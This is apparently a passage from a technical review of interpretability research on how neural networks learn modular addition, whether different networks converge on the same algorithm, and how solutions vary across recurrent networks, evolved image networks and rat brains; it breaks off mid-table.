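The network receives two numbers, a and b, and scores each possible answer from 0 to n − 1, where n is the modulus. Its answer is the number with the highest score. It first replaces each input with an embedding, a list of perhaps 128 values that training adjusts. Before training, the numbers are unrelated labels, and nothing in their embeddings indicates that 4 is next to 5.

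After training, the embeddings often lie on circles. On a circle of frequency f, the number a sits at an angle of 360° × fa/n. If n is 12 and f is 1, the numbers sit as they do on a clock face. If f is 5 instead, each number lies 150° beyond the previous one, so 0 sits between 5 and 7. A network usually has several circles of different frequencies, each in its own plane of the embedding space.

The circles are surprising because a theory called neural collapse predicts that a network sorting inputs into K equally common classes will spread the classes as far apart as possible, which takes K − 1 dimensions, or 96 for addition modulo 97. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, instead found a circle in two dimensions. They explain it partly by weight decay, a penalty on large connection strengths that researchers commonly add during training. Spreading the classes over 96 dimensions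 improves the scores only slightly over the circle but incurs a much larger penalty. With more classes, weaker weight decay is enough to favor the circle.

In their account, the last layer's weights first settle into a regular polygon. The training signal that reaches the embeddings then lies in the polygon's plane, weight decay shrinks the parts of the embeddings outside that plane, and the symmetry of the task spaces the numbers evenly around a circle. The circle is therefore partly a product of the training procedure. But the account starts from a last layer that already lies in a single plane, and most of the networks discussed below have several circles.

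### Adding angles or averaging points

A network that has placed its numbers on a circle can add them in at least two ways. The first, which researchers call the clock, adds the angles. On the circle of frequency 1, 5 lies at 150° and 10 at 300°. Together they make 450°, a full turn plus 90°, and 90° is the position of 3. The network stores coordinates and not angles, roughly (−0.87, 0.5) for 5 and (0.5, −0.87) for 10, so it needs two identities from school trigonometry:

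cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The first gives −0.43 + 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The result is (0, 1), the position of 3.

The second way, called the pizza, averages the two points. The midpoint between 5 and 10 is about (−0.18, −0.18), in the direction of 225°, half of 450°. The midpoint between 1 and 2, which also add to 3, lies in the opposite direction, at 45°. All pairs that add to 3 have midpoints on this line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The points nearest to a given line form two opposite slices, like slices of a pizza, and the network has to determine which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

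It can do so with absolute values, which are the same on both sides of the centre. Subtracting the absolute value of the midpoint's second coordinate from that of its first gives 0.18 − 0.18 = 0. On axes turned by 45°, the midpoint's coordinates are −0.26 and 0, so the same subtraction gives 0.26. Together, the two differences form the vector (0, 0.26), which points towards 3 again but is only about a quarter as long as the clock's.

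The scores for a candidate answer c are

clock: cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

pizza: approximately |cos(πf(a − b)/n)| × cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

The extra factor in the pizza algorithm's score is the distance from the circle's centre to the midpoint between the two inputs. This distance shrinks as the inputs move apart on the circle.

| Sum modulo 12 | Answer | Clock's score for the answer | Pizza's score for the answer |
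|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 + 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 + 8 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Since 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although their sum is different. The pizza algorithm has no signal for such pairs, so it cannot distinguish their sums. If the modulus is odd, such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the signal is only about 0.03 for the pairs that come closest. Using several circles solves the problem, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

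The two methods also need different operations. The clock has to multiply one input's coordinates by the other's. A transformer can do this with attention, which passes information between inputs, because attention weights each input by numbers computed from the inputs themselves. The pizza needs only absolute values, which a pair of ReLU units can compute, one for positive values and one for negative.

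### From one algorithm to several

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, were the first to work out how small transformers do modular addition. They were studying grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, gets new sums right. They found that the mechanism behind this new ability, the clock, grows gradually during the apparent standstill, and that training then removes the memorized answers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes the learned algorithm as trigonometric identities.

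*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks use one algorithm for a much larger class of tasks than modular addition. These tasks involve combining elements of a group, which is a set of operations where doing any two in turn has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and each can be undone. The rotations of a clock hand form a group, and so do the ways of shuffling five cards. In the proposed algorithm, the network represents each element as a matrix and combines two elements by multiplying their matrices. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the clock algorithm is a special case.

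Four of the networks learned addition modulo 113 from different random starts and ended up with different sets of frequencies: 16, 30 and 56; 43, 49, 52 and 53; 19, 25, 33 and 56; and 11, 12 and 18. The difference is minor because 113 is prime, which means that multiplying every number by a suitable constant turns a circle of one frequency into a circle of any other.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported a more serious difference in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention was fixed to weight both inputs equally. Both learned addition modulo 59 and had circular embeddings, but the network with fixed attention seemed to use the pizza algorithm rather than the clock algorithm.

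A network that uses the pizza algorithm with a single circle should fail at certain distances between a and b. With only one of its circles kept, the fixed-attention network's accuracy dropped to 32.8%, and it got no sums right at those distances. With three circles, accuracy rose to 91.4%. The ordinary transformer's accuracy did not depend on the distance between the inputs. The pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores for a single circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

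A further test used gradients, which measure how a score responds to small changes in each embedding. In the pizza algorithm, making the same small change to the embedding of either a or b has the same effect. In the clock algorithm, the effects generally differ because each input is multiplied by the other. On a scale where 100% means identical gradients, the result was 99% for the fixed-attention network and 33% for the ordinary transformer.

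Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between these two extremes. Networks with weak attention mostly learned the pizza and those with strong attention mostly learned the clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock. Some networks seemed to use the clock on some of their circles and the pizza on others. If these labels are right, details of a network's design, rather than the task, determine which algorithm it learns.

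Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles, and only 6% to 12% of transformers with two to four layers did. The other embeddings included lines and three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

There is also evidence against the proposal about groups. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained to combine shuffles relied on cosets instead of matrix multiplication. Cosets are the equal-sized classes that a smaller group divides a larger one into. For example, all the shuffles that move the top card to fourth place form a coset. If the first shuffle moves the top card to fourth place and the second moves the fourth card to second place, then the combined shuffle moves the top card to second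 place. This narrows the combined shuffle to one coset, and a few more facts of the same kind identify the shuffle completely.

### Approximate remainders

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these accounts describe versions of one algorithm. They based this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits one problem about remainders into several smaller ones.

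Since 12 is 3 × 4, one can add 5 and 10 modulo 12 by working modulo 3 and modulo 4. Modulo 3, the inputs leave remainders of 2 and 1, which add up to 0, so the answer is 0, 3, 6 or 9. Modulo 4, they leave 1 and 2, which add up to 3, so the answer is 3, 7 or 11. The only number on both lists is 3. Each list is a coset, and the Chinese remainder theorem guarantees exactly one number in common whenever the smaller moduli share no factor and multiply to the original one.

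A network can represent these cosets with circles. On the circle of frequency 4, the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9 all fall on the same point, so a unit that responds to that point responds to the whole coset. But 59 is prime and has no smaller moduli to use, and every frequency puts its 59 numbers at 59 different points. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduced approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie near one another on a circle without coinciding. Let d be the number one has to add to move a single place round the circle. An approximate coset around c is then

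{c − k₁d, ..., c − d, c, c + d, ..., c + k₂d}

where k₁ and k₂ say how far the set extends on each side.

On the circle of frequency 5 modulo 12, d is 5, because adding 5 turns the position by 750°, or two full turns and 30°. The neighbours of 3 are therefore 8 and 10, and the next ones out are 1 and 5. A wave of this frequency with its peak at 3 is positive for 1, 3, 5, 8 and 10. A wave of frequency 1 with the same peak is positive for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. With either wave alone, 3 scores 1 and its closest rivals score 0.87. If a network adds the two waves, 3 scores 2 and its closest rivals, 1 and 5, score only 1 each. This resembles the theorem's method of finding the number that several overlapping sets share, except that membership in the network's sets is a matter of degree.

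Each unit in a network's first layer adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b* and passes on the total if it is positive. The unit responds most when *a* is near one preferred number and *b* is near another, and it raises the scores of answers near the sum of those two numbers. According to McCracken and colleagues, the clock and the pizza both carry out this scheme. The cosets of shuffles also fit the scheme, since an exact coset is a special case of an approximate one.

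The account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose we choose m frequencies at random and want the right answer to lead every other by more than a fraction δ of its own score, with probability at least ρ. McCracken and colleagues prove that this will happen if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Five frequencies are enough to give a lead of a tenth with 90% probability when n is 59, and nine are enough when n is 5,900. This number grows with the logarithm of n, just as the exact theorem splits a modulus n into at most about log n parts.

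McCracken and colleagues tested the account on transformers with ordinary and fixed attention and on feedforward networks, which have no attention, each with one to four layers. They varied the training settings and used both prime and composite moduli. Waves fitted first-layer units very closely. In many cases, the network still got every sum right when the researchers replaced the units' actual inputs with the fitted waves. To fit the later layers of transformers, they had to add a second kind of wave, which depends directly on a + b. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as predicted. When the modulus was 66, the networks favoured frequencies that give exact cosets.

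### A disc in both kinds of network

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025), a second paper by much the same group, compared clock and pizza networks directly and reported that the two have nearly the same representations. It took all the first-layer units that share a frequency and studied the shape that their combined inputs trace out over every pair (a, b).

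If the first-layer units are simple waves, only a few shapes are possible. Let x and y be the angles of a and b. A unit's input is then cos(x + p) + cos(y + q), where p and q, the phases, determine which values of a and b it prefers. If p equals q, the input can be rewritten as

(cos x + cos y) cos p − (sin x + sin y) sin p

Every such unit is a weighted sum of the same two quantities, cos x + cos y and sin x + sin y, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. The units together therefore trace out a filled disc. If p and q are unrelated, the units depend on four quantities, the sine and cosine of each angle, and together they trace out a torus, like the surface of a ring doughnut. The clock account predicts a third shape, a circle on which each point represents one value of a + b.

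Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one network of each kind that Zhong and colleagues had published. Both had a disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in each. They then trained hundreds of networks of four designs and compared the phases. In both kinds of transformer, p and q were nearly always close. On a measure of distance between distributions, where zero means identical, the two kinds of transformer differed by 0.02 to 0.03. Both differed by 0.17 to 0.21 from a plain network that receives the two embeddings side by side and whose phases were mostly unrelated.

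They also distinguished shapes by counting holes, which stretching does not change. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed hollow. In networks with several layers, both kinds of transformer mostly had a disc in the first layer and a disc or a circle in later ones. The plain network went from a torus straight to a circle.

The results are good evidence that first-layer representations in clock networks are not what the clock account predicts. The claim that the two kinds of transformer learn the same algorithm is stronger than that. The remaining difference between them is small, but larger than chance would explain. The older gradient test misclassifies some networks but still separates the two kinds quite well on average, by a distance of 0.77, which the paper labels a very strong difference. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found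 that some units in the ordinary transformers respond partly to a + b directly, which they attribute to attention acting as a weak multiplier. The ordinary transformer thus seems to use mostly the pizza algorithm with a little of the clock, which is close to the hybrids that Zhong and colleagues had suggested.

The plain network does not share the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues include this network in their unified account because adding the torus's coordinates in pairs produces the disc, but the addition loses information. The disc merges 5 + 10 with 10 + 5, which the torus distinguishes, and it also merges all opposite pairs when the modulus is even. The two networks are therefore not weakly aligned in Yamins and Nayebi's sense, which rules out maps that merge states.

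### One algorithm or a family

The unified account would be empty if every network fit it, and parts of it come close to that. McCracken and colleagues prove that units in the first layer respond to approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that any unit shaped like a wave satisfies the theorem. Their definition also sets no limit on how far an approximate coset can extend in either direction. Once we know that the units are waves, we learn almost nothing more by finding approximate cosets.

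The claim that the units are waves, however, could be false. A network might place the numbers on a line, add them, and subtract n if the total is n or more. Its units would respond to ranges of totals, and replacing them with a few fitted waves would ruin its accuracy. Networks with the line-like embeddings that Zhong and colleagues found are obvious candidates. The curved embeddings they found are less likely to contradict the claim, because waves of different frequencies can combine to produce them.

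The predicted number of frequencies does not hold for feedforward networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding. These networks learn every available frequency, which is 29 for a modulus of 59, so the number grows in proportion to n. Adding either a second layer or a trainable embedding reduces it to a handful. McCracken and colleagues report this and limit their prediction to networks with at least one of these additions, but they do not know why the change occurs. They conjecture that their account extends to the groups between modular addition and shuffling, but they have not tested those groups.

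McCracken and colleagues call their scheme an abstract algorithm, a template that different circuits can fill in, and they suggest in an appendix that it belongs to Marr's computational level. That seems wrong, because the computational level describes what the networks compute, which is modular addition, and splitting the sum into overlapping sets is a way of computing it. The scheme is better described as a family of algorithms at the algorithmic level. Mergesort and quicksort also belong to a family, since both divide a list to sort it, but they are still two algorithms. The clock and the pizza would also be two algorithms in one family if some networks multiplied coordinates and others took absolute values. One could then accept both the 2023 and the 2025 accounts by stating the level of detail at which each applies. But the finding that both kinds of transformer have a disc contradicts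 the 2023 account at its own level of detail.

### Many explanations of one small network

The question so far, whether two networks share an algorithm, assumes that each network has one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* using XOR, a logic function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR is the smallest case of modular addition, with a modulus of 2. They asked whether only one explanation of a network meets the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability, a property they call identifiability, after a similar idea in statistics.

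XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accept either. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to search exhaustively. They looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit.

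A single unit can be interpreted in several ways. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The unit computes OR if we count every activation above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only those above 1.5. We have no basis in the unit itself for choosing between these thresholds, and the number of possible interpretations multiplies with each additional unit.

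They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for units that could hold each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two to five units, the median number of explanations found through circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. This fits the spirit of the contravariance principle, although the principle concerns differences between networks and the experiment counts explanations of a single network.

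Méloux and colleagues accept as reasonable the view that the number of explanations does not matter if each one predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. The number still matters for convergence, because if two networks each have thousands of valid explanations, finding one that fits both is weak evidence that they work alike.

Another reply is that some of the standards are too lenient. A circuit that computes XOR on its own shows that the network contains enough machinery for the job, but not that the whole network relies on that circuit, since spare machinery is common. Méloux and colleagues themselves suggest requiring a causal reason for leaving parts out. This would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits, but the 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they already passed a causal test in which the experimenters altered the network's activations. Preferring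 the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate.

One could also object that the networks are tiny. Méloux and colleagues answer that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should explain why. As a partial check, they trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Even this network is much smaller than a language model.

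### When any network fits any algorithm

The causal test behind the 159 matches comes from a theory called causal abstraction. In this theory, a network implements an algorithm if one can translate the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable.

Suppose we suspect that a network adds modulo 12 by computing the answer's remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4. We run it on 5 + 10, where these remainders are 0 and 3, and then on 1 + 3, where they are 1 and 0. We then repeat the first run, but set the part of the network that we think holds the remainder modulo 3 to its state from the second run. If we are right, the network should output 7, the only number from 0 to 11 with remainders 1 and 3, even though 7 is not the answer to either sum. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps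 that produce the predicted output.

The variable may be spread over many units, so researchers first apply a map that recombines the units' activations. They usually allow only linear maps, but the theory does not require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any invertible map is allowed, every network implements every algorithm for its task under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumption is that the network's layers keep different inputs distinct. If they do, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's variables itself.

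Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. They used untrained language models and a task in which the model has to name the right person, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to ...". With non-linear maps, they reached 100% accuracy on swaps, although an untrained model cannot do the task. An untrained network scrambles its input but keeps the information in it, so the map itself could perform the computation that the task requires. The invertible recoding that Nayebi's Corollary 5 guarantees between two minimal memories is therefore weak evidence of a shared procedure.

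Linear maps avoid the problem, but networks are not guaranteed to store every feature linearly, and several studies have found some that are not stored this way. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss an algorithm that is there, while those who allow every map will find any algorithm they look for. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and know of no principled way to balance the two risks.

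The choice of maps also affects the comparison of the clock with the pizza, which are different representations under affine maps but nearly the same under slightly more powerful ones. The pizza's midpoints for 1 + 2 and 7 + 8 lie opposite each other, at 45° and 225°, yet both sums equal 3, so the clock represents them by the same point. No affine map can turn the pizza's midpoints into the clock's points, because it would have to send opposite midpoints to the same point for every answer. A map that can take absolute values can do this, except for pairs whose midpoint is at the centre.

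Researchers might resolve this by measuring how complex a map has to be, as well as whether one exists. Sutter and colleagues found that as language models trained, simpler maps could reach a perfect score. This suggests that networks carry out more of the algorithm themselves as they train, leaving less for the map to do, and that the simplest successful map gives some indication of how much. Researchers would still have to agree on how to measure complexity, and different measures could rank the same two algorithms differently.

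## Networks with the same behaviour but different insides

Researchers can train many networks to the same standard on the same task and measure how much they differ, instead of trying to read the algorithm of one trained network. Variation among systems that perform a task equally well is called degeneracy. Most of this work uses recurrent networks, whose activity at each moment depends on their activity the moment before. One can picture the state of such a network as a moving point that may come to rest at a fixed point or keep going round a loop.

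Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) compared thousands of recurrent networks trained on a few standard tasks. The geometry of the activity varied with the networks' design, but the fixed points and similar features were much the same. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, found more variety. In their simplest case, they trained 10,000 networks of two units, whose activities start at 1 and 0 and must reach 0 and 1 at time 10. Some networks came to rest near the target, some circled past it, and some passed through it and faded to zero. All three kinds succeed, because the task requires nothing after time 10.

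Turner and colleagues also trained 400 larger networks on each of three tasks, and the networks for each task fell into a handful of types. In one task, two pulses mark an interval, and the network has to respond after a second interval of the same length. Some networks follow a single path of activity that ends in a response, and the second pulse moves them back to an earlier point on it. Others use separate paths for the two intervals. Both methods work on the intervals used in training, but if the second pulse comes much later than usual, a network with a single path responds before the pulse arrives. Turner and colleagues suggest that they found more variety than the 2019 study because they used different tasks and tested the networks on unfamiliar inputs.

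### Three measures of degeneracy

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, investigated what makes solutions vary. They trained 3,400 networks, 50 from different random starting weights in each of 68 conditions. There were four tasks:

- remembering the last signal on each of several channels (the flip-flop task)
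- judging which of two pulses was larger, with a delay between them (delayed discrimination)
- producing a wave of a requested frequency
- tracking position from speed and direction (path integration)

Training stopped shortly after a network reached a set error for its task, so the networks being compared performed about equally well.

The behavioural measure is how much the networks' errors vary on trials that last longer than those in training. If Lᵢ is the error of network i, L̄ is the average error and N is the number of networks, then

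behavioural degeneracy = √( (1/N) Σ (Lᵢ − L̄)² )

Error is a coarse measure because it may count two networks as alike even when their estimates of position drift in opposite directions.

To compare dynamics, Huang and colleagues fit a matrix A to each network that predicts its next state from its recent states. The distance between two networks is

d = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the minimum is over all rotations and reflections C. Suppose the activity of one two-unit network makes a quarter turn at each step, while that of another stays where it is. The distance between them is 2, whichever C one chooses. Two networks that both make quarter turns are at distance 0, even if one turns clockwise and the other anticlockwise, because a reflection converts one into the other. Dynamical degeneracy is the average distance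 over all pairs of networks.

The third measure compares the matrices W of connection strengths between units:

d = min ‖W₁ − Pᵀ W₂ P‖

Here P ranges over all ways of renumbering the units, since the numbering is arbitrary. In these networks, reversing the sign of a unit's total input only reverses the sign of its output. Reversing the sign of a unit's bias and of all its connections to and from the rest of the network therefore also leaves what the network does unchanged. The measure treats the two versions as different, so some weight degeneracy has no effect on behaviour or dynamics.

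### Why harder tasks pull dynamics together and push weights apart

Huang and colleagues made the tasks harder by adding channels. In delayed discrimination, they also tried lengthening the delay and asking for the size of the difference between the pulses as well as its sign. The table shows the effects of increasing task difficulty and of three other changes.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
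|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Larger network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Regularization | more alike | more alike | more alike |

Huang and colleagues use the contravariance principle to explain the effect on dynamics. A network that remembers three channels can also remember one, so the harder versions of the task count as harder under Cao and Yamins's definition. The result is more informative than the principle, which is true by definition.

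To check the dynamical measure, Huang and colleagues compared two halves of the same network's activity. The distances were about a tenth of those between networks, so the differences between networks are real. But these baseline distances also tended to be smaller for the hardest version of each task than for the easiest, and in path integration they fell by about half. Some of the apparent convergence could therefore come from the measure giving smaller distances on harder tasks.

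Huang and colleagues give two reasons why the weights diverge. One is that good solutions to a harder task may lie further apart, separated by regions of weights that perform badly. The other is feature learning, in which a network changes its internal activity to suit the task. A network can sometimes solve an easy task using the random responses it started with, which researchers call lazy learning. Harder tasks require larger changes to the weights, and when networks start from different points, larger changes can leave them further apart.

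To test the second reason, they kept the task the same and divided each network's output by a number γ, adjusting the learning rate to match. A larger γ forces the internal activity to change more during training. As predicted, the dynamics became more alike and the weights less alike. Errors on longer trials became more varied, perhaps because these networks fitted the training trials too closely. Since the task hadn't changed, the experiment also shows that how similar the dynamics are depends partly on how the networks learn.

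Larger weights could also explain part of the divergence. Doubling every weight in two networks doubles the distance between them, even though the pattern of differences stays the same. The effect of weight size also complicates the results for regularization, which here means adding a penalty that favours simpler connections. Huang and colleagues used one penalty that pushes many weights towards zero and another that favours a few dominant patterns of connection. They argue that both remove features the task doesn't need. That is plausible and fits the dynamical results, but a penalty that shrinks the weights also automatically reduces the distances between networks.

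The measured effect of network size on the weights has a similar problem. If corresponding weights in two networks of n units typically differ by s, the distance between their weights is about sn. To compare networks of different sizes, Huang and colleagues divide this distance by the number of weights, n², which gives s/n. Doubling the width therefore halves the measure even if s stays the same. This makes the result for dynamics better evidence that larger networks converge. That result held on all four tasks when feature learning was kept constant. In ordinary training, however, the widest networks trained on the flip-flop task learned more lazily, and their dynamics varied more.

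Yamins and Nayebi's theorems don't explain why wider networks should agree, since their guarantee of matching units weakens as a layer widens. Huang and colleagues suggest that extra units help training avoid getting stuck. Network size may also partly explain the variety that Turner and colleagues found, because their networks had only 20 to 50 units, while most of Huang's had 128.

### Similar shapes and similar motion

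Huang and colleagues also used a geometric measure called SVCCA, which finds the main directions of activity in each network and measures how strongly the two sets can be made to correlate. Its results did not consistently follow those of the dynamical measure, so two networks could become more alike in how their activity changed over time without becoming more alike in its geometry, or the reverse.

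This is because SVCCA treats each moment as a separate sample. Shuffling the moments of two recordings in the same way would not change SVCCA's result, but it would ruin the matrices that predict the next state. Huang and colleagues argue that the dynamical measure suits recurrent networks better because these networks compute by moving from state to state. That seems right if the question is about the networks' algorithm, which includes steps as well as representations.

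How well the experiment supports the contravariance principle depends on the measure used. Huang and colleagues say the experiment validates the principle, and their dynamical results do support the informal version. The experiment gives much less support to Yamins and Nayebi's theorems, which start from networks whose activations match under affine maps. SVCCA comes closer to testing that condition.

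An average distance also doesn't show which features networks share. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, studied 20 networks trained to switch between four rhythms. In every network, a largely separate population of units produced the slowest rhythm. The populations for the other three rhythms overlapped in ways that varied between networks, and the networks also differed in how they switched between rhythms.

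### Alternatives that ordinary training misses

Even if every trained network finds the same solution, the task may allow others. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) looked for them in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*. In one task, a network receives two noisy signals and a cue, and must keep a running total of the signal the cue selects. They trained 40 ordinary networks, ten at each of four scales of random starting weights. All 40 stored the total as a position along a line of nearly fixed points, with one line for each cue.

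Qian and Pehlevan then trained a new network with a penalty for resembling an ordinary one:

new loss = task error + λS

S measures how well a linear map can predict the old network's activity from the new network's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. S excludes the activity that directly produces the output, since two successful networks have to share it. If S instead measured how well the old network predicts the new one, the new network could copy the old solution and still lower the penalty by adding a lot of irrelevant activity.

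The penalized networks solved the task with oscillating activity, keeping the total in a changing pattern instead of at a resting point. On the flip-flop task, penalized networks remembered their signals without the stable fixed points that Huang and colleagues describe as the usual solution. Some of the penalized networks did better than ordinary networks under difficult, unfamiliar conditions.

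Qian and Pehlevan kept the task and architecture the same and changed only what training rewarded. Their result shows that ordinary networks can end up alike because training is biased towards simple solutions. Huang and colleagues varied the task, the size of the networks and the strength of feature learning separately, but they trained every network by gradient descent. Their experiment can therefore show that gradient descent finds more similar solutions when tasks are harder, but not that fewer kinds of solution exist.

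### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks produced by different search processes. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A small network draws each image by computing each pixel's colour from its position and its distance from the centre. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the parents' networks, occasionally adding units and connections. Visitors did not need to aim for a particular picture, but one line of images led to a skull.

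Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an equivalent network with ordinary layers. They then trained a second network with the same layered design, starting from new random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent. The two networks' pictures look identical. Since every pixel is an input, the networks match more closely in function than two networks that only have the same average error on a task.

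The networks differ greatly inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, symmetry appears only in the final output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network can open the skull's mouth or make the skull wink, while doing so in the other network distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the first kind of organization "unified" and "factored", because it encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate, and they call the second "fractured" and "entangled".

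A simpler example is |x|, the distance of x from zero. One network might calculate |x| and multiply it by a single weight k. Another might multiply x by a weight a when x is positive and −x by a weight b when x is negative. If all three weights are 1, the two networks give the same output for every x. But changing k alters both sides of the graph, whereas changing a alters only the side where x is positive.

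This difference affects how much the networks forget when they learn something new. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeatedly trained networks towards a new pattern and back, using only part of the range of inputs. They then measured how well the networks still performed on the rest. Networks with unified representations, including some built by hand to compute |x|, forgot much less than fractured ones. This advantage depended on the new pattern fitting the network's existing organization and not being too different from the old one.

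The contrast between the two skull networks remained when Kumar and colleagues looked at the activity along other axes and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. This suggests that the networks don't simply use different coordinates for the same representation. They also don't contradict Yamins and Nayebi's theorems, which apply only to networks with no redundant units.

### Search process or wiring?

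The two skull networks have the same output and layered design, so these can't explain why their organization differs. But the searches that produced them differed in several ways. Picbreeder started with small networks and added to them, people chose which images survived, and symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before the skull did. Gradient descent had to copy a finished image. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the absence of a fixed goal matters more than evolution itself. They cite earlier work in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm, when given a Picbreeder image as a target, produced networks with more units and connections than the originals.

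*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a later experiment that replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with AI models that can interpret images. Changing the weights of a skull network evolved this way mostly produced other skulls, with smoother changes than in the network trained by gradient descent. However, no weights controlled just the mouth or the eyes. Evolution with a series of choices thus seems to produce some of the organization that human choices produced, but perhaps not all of it. The comparison is suggestive at best, since it involves only one skull.

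Wiring is another possible cause. Kumar's layered version allows many connections that the original Picbreeder network lacked. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the original sparse wiring, replaced most of the weights with random ones and trained the network by gradient descent. Many of its units developed symmetrical patterns, though the organization was less clear than in the original. Do and colleagues also started with a dense network and repeatedly removed units that closely resembled others in the same layer, cutting it from 5,477 weights to 343. This also produced more orderly features, but standard methods of removing the same number of weights did not.

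Gradient descent can therefore find a partly unified solution when the wiring favours one. This weakens the case that gradient descent alone is the cause, but the search process still matters because evolution produced the sparse wiring. Separating the two causes would require running both kinds of search on the same range of wirings with the same goals.

### Rats that make the same decisions differently

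Animals that perform the same task can also use different computations. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained rats to listen to 1.3 seconds of randomly timed pulses. Each pulse came from the left or right and was high or low in pitch. In some blocks of trials, the rat had to ignore pitch and turn towards the side with more pulses. In others, it had to ignore location and turn right if most pulses were high and left if most were low. The same sounds could therefore require opposite turns in different blocks.

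Pagan and colleagues recorded from the frontal cortex of seven rats. Information about the irrelevant feature still reached this region, so something had to stop it from affecting the choice. As evidence builds up, the activity moves along a line, called the choice axis, towards "left" or "right". A pulse pushes the activity in a direction i, and the activity then settles back onto the line. The selection vector s describes how much each part of the push counts once the activity has settled. The final movement along the line is s · i, calculated by multiplying the corresponding entries of s and i and adding the results.

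To solve the task, a pulse must move the activity further when its feature is relevant (R) than when it is irrelevant (I). Pagan and colleagues split the difference into parts:

s_R · i_R − s_I · i_I = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī

Bars mean averages over the two contexts, and Δ means the difference between the contexts. The change in input, Δi, can lie along the choice axis or across it, which gives three basic solutions. In the simplified examples below, the first number in each pair is the component along the choice axis.

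| What changes | Push i (relevant; irrelevant) | Selection vector s (relevant; irrelevant) | Immediate movement | Final movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input along the axis | (1, 0); (0, 0) | (1, 1); (1, 1) | 1; 0 | 1; 0 |
| Input across the axis | (0, 1); (0, 0) | (1, 1); (1, 1) | 0; 0 | 1; 0 |
| Selection vector | (0, 1); (0, 1) | (1, 1); (1, 0) | 0; 0 | 1; 0 |

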